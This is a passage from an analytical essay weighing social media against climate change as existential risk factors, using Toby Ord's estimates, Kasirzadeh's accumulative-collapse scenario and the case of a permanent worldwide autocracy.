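The case is easier to make for pandemics. Governments need people to isolate, get tested and accept vaccines, all of which depend on trust. *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, 2021) points out that scientists were unusually united and vocal about COVID-19, yet failed to mobilise political leaders and public opinion behind basic health measures. The estimate that sceptical content on Facebook may have kept up to three million Americans from getting vaccinated also supports the case.

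COVID-19 is an imperfect guide to a disease that could end civilisation. Because it killed about one in 100 or fewer of the people it infected, many people could doubt the danger without seeing anyone in their own household die. A disease that killed half the people it infected would be harder to dismiss. Hoang's worry about distraction also doesn't fit COVID-19 well, since people discussed it widely on social media in 2020. Distraction is more likely to matter before an outbreak, when laboratory safety is a dull subject competing with many others for attention.

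Preventing an engineered pandemic depends largely on securing laboratories, controlling who can order dangerous DNA and enforcing arms treaties. Specialists and officials do most of this work out of public view. Social media feeds could affect it by influencing who gets elected, or by making a legislature too divided to fund it, but this effect is less direct than their effect on vaccination.

With AI, it is unclear even whether social media raises or lowers the risk. A few companies and governments make the most important decisions, and a legislature divided by social media might fail to regulate them, which would increase the risk. But voters could also learn about a dangerous system through social media and demand that regulators act. The effect, good or bad, should be large if safety depends on public pressure and very small if it depends on engineers solving a technical problem.

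### Climate change is a risk factor too

So far the comparison has been unfair to climate change, because it counts the indirect harm from social media and only the direct harm from warming. Ord thinks that warming also makes other catastrophes more likely. It increases tension between countries and uses up governments' capacity to cooperate on other things. He guessed that this indirect contribution is between 0.1% and 1%, on top of the direct 0.1%. Social media therefore ranks higher only if:

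g(social media) × R > 0.1% + g(climate) × R

Dividing by R gives:

g(social media) > g(climate) + 0.6 percentage points

Ord's range implies that g for climate change is between 0.6% and 6%, so social media would need a g between 1.2% and 6.6% to rank above it. His figure for great-power war is 10%. Fixing social media would therefore have to do between about an eighth and two-thirds as much for humanity's survival as abolishing war between great powers, which is possible but no longer an easy condition to meet.

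Ord calls these very rough guesses, and they aren't entirely consistent. He also suggested that the stress of ordinary climate change might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth, which on his figures would be 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his own range. He added that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger danger than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. If they are right, it is even harder to argue that social media is the greater existential risk.

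Ord is wary of arguments that need two rare disasters to coincide, because two events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, unless something connects them. This warning applies less to social media than to some other factors, because distrust is already widespread and would be present whenever a disaster arrived, but ordinary warming is also already happening.

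### Why nobody knows g

No experiment can measure g, because nobody can compare many civilisations with and without social media and count how many survive. The trials measure how warmly people rate a political party, and several unmeasured steps separate that rating from a catastrophe.

A hypothetical example shows how small the missing quantity could be. Suppose that a safeguard, such as a strict treaty on dangerous pathogens and AI, would halve total existential risk, and that better feeds would raise the chance of governments adopting it from 50% to 51%. If the risk without the safeguard is S, expected risk falls from 0.75 × S to 0.745 × S, a cut of about 0.7%. That would be enough to match Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change, yet no survey or historical record could distinguish a one-point increase in the treaty's chances from no increase at all.

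Researchers have therefore relied on imagined crises. Seger and colleagues developed theirs in workshops, and Demos, a British think tank, has since done the same with the Alan Turing Institute. Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security* reports the conclusion that epistemic security is fast becoming a main factor in how well societies cope with crises. Workshops like these can find weak points, such as a warning system that people no longer believe, but they can't show how often those weak points would decide whether civilisation survives.

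The value of g could even be negative, because social media also helps people respond to danger. According to *The bright side of social media information overload for anti-COVID-19 behaviors*, 45% of people use social media for emergency responses in a crisis, compared with 16% who use dedicated emergency apps. Rescuers can learn where to go from posts made at the scene. In December 2019 the Chinese doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in an online chat group about a new SARS-like illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Stricter control of what the police considered false information would have suppressed a true warning about COVID-19.

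Much depends on what Ord's button removes. If it removes social media altogether, the benefits go too. If it only replaces engagement-based ranking, as Harris would prefer, people could still raise the alarm and organise. Wiblin and Harris discuss redesigned platforms as potentially "the largest mass-coordination engine we've ever had". But replacing the ranking would leave much of the harm in place, since a chronological feed can also carry lies and incitement. A rushed replacement might also be unsafe. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom rejected a proposal to shrink social networks immediately, because sudden shocks to complex systems often cause failures that spread.

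The same reasoning would rank many other problems above climate change. Poor education makes voters easier to mislead, and corruption lets a laboratory bribe its inspectors. Either could plausibly add 0.6% to total risk. Ord calls better education a possible "security factor", the opposite of a risk factor, but he calls the idea of such factors dangerous. People who want to reduce existential risk could use it to justify working on almost anything they already cared about. To single out social media, the film's defenders would have to show that it does more damage than these other conditions or would be easier to fix.

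Changing a ranking formula is probably easier than ending corruption, because a few companies control the formulas and could change them in weeks. That is a good reason to work on social media even if climate change is the greater danger.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Ord's calculation treats each factor separately, but the damage might come from many problems building up together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, from an "accumulative" one. In the second kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but add up to a significant total.

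Her example is set in 2040. Fake media has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. After years of manipulated media, people distrust each other too much to restore order, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

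This scenario makes Harris's fear of a society that can't heal itself more specific. Distrust prevents recovery from a catastrophe that something else started. However, Wiblin pointed out to Ord that each added detail makes a story less likely, even though people find it more believable. Kasirzadeh can reply that many other combinations could have the same result, and that she isn't predicting this one.

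She answers the objection that past collapses were not permanent by saying that the modern world is much more interconnected. COVID-19, for instance, quickly disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild. The pandemic also showed that an interconnected world can recover quickly, since global output passed its 2019 level in 2021.

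A harder problem for Kasirzadeh's theory is that nobody knows where the breaking point is. She wants institutions to watch for critical thresholds but leaves it to later research to determine what those thresholds are. Climate scientists can at least estimate a threshold for coral reefs, but no one knows whether a society collapses when its parties' ratings are 60 degrees apart or 90, or whether such a point exists at all. Without a known threshold, it is unclear whether the small effects in the trials are steps towards collapse or will stay small.

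Luke Kemp, who led "Climate Endgame", also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, which criticises existential-risk research for "simplistic, threat-based models". The criticism also applies to g × R, because g has no single value. A false report might matter little in a calm year and a great deal during a nuclear stand-off. This is a reason to distrust any exact ranking, including one that puts climate change first.

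### Lasting autocracy

Social media might also contribute to an existential catastrophe without making any other disaster worse. The sceptic in the 2020 discussion wondered whether the film meant that surveillance by technology companies could create a global dystopia from which nobody could recover. This would be a direct route, so its probability can be set beside the one for climate change:

risk = chance of worldwide autocracy × chance that it is permanent × share due to social media

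If each of these were 10%, the result would be 0.1%, the same as Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change. Those inputs are invented, and lowering any one of them to 1% would make the result ten times smaller.

The film offers some support for the first step. In a news clip transcribed on Scraps from the Loft, Maria Ressa describes what happened in a country that gets its information from Facebook: "Democracy crumbled quickly. Six months." She had reported on the rise of Rodrigo Duterte, who became president of the Philippines in 2016 with the help of a large social media campaign. But damage to a democracy can be fast and severe without being permanent. Duterte left office in 2022 at the end of his single term, and in 2025 the police arrested him on a warrant from the International Criminal Court.

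A worldwide autocracy might last longer than past autocracies. Many dictatorships have fallen after losing a war or because their citizens could see that people abroad lived better. Neither could happen if every country were under the same kind of rule. Rulers would still die, and their successors would still fight over power unless technology gave one faction complete control.

A feed ranked for engagement probably wouldn't be that technology, because it can spread anger at the government as easily as anger at its opponents. This is one reason autocrats block or censor platforms they don't control. In discussing threats to democracy, Kasirzadeh points to AI-powered surveillance and to spyware, which governments in Greece and Poland have used against politicians and activists. People may censor themselves just because they think someone is watching. Social media companies hold data that would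 help such a government, but it could also get data from phones, cameras and banks.

Harris imagines a different end state, in which "no one believes anything true" and everyone thinks the government is lying. That could suit a dictator just as well as a public that believes his propaganda, because people who trust nobody can't organise against him. Social media could help dictators gain power, but nobody has shown how social media would stop every future generation from removing them.
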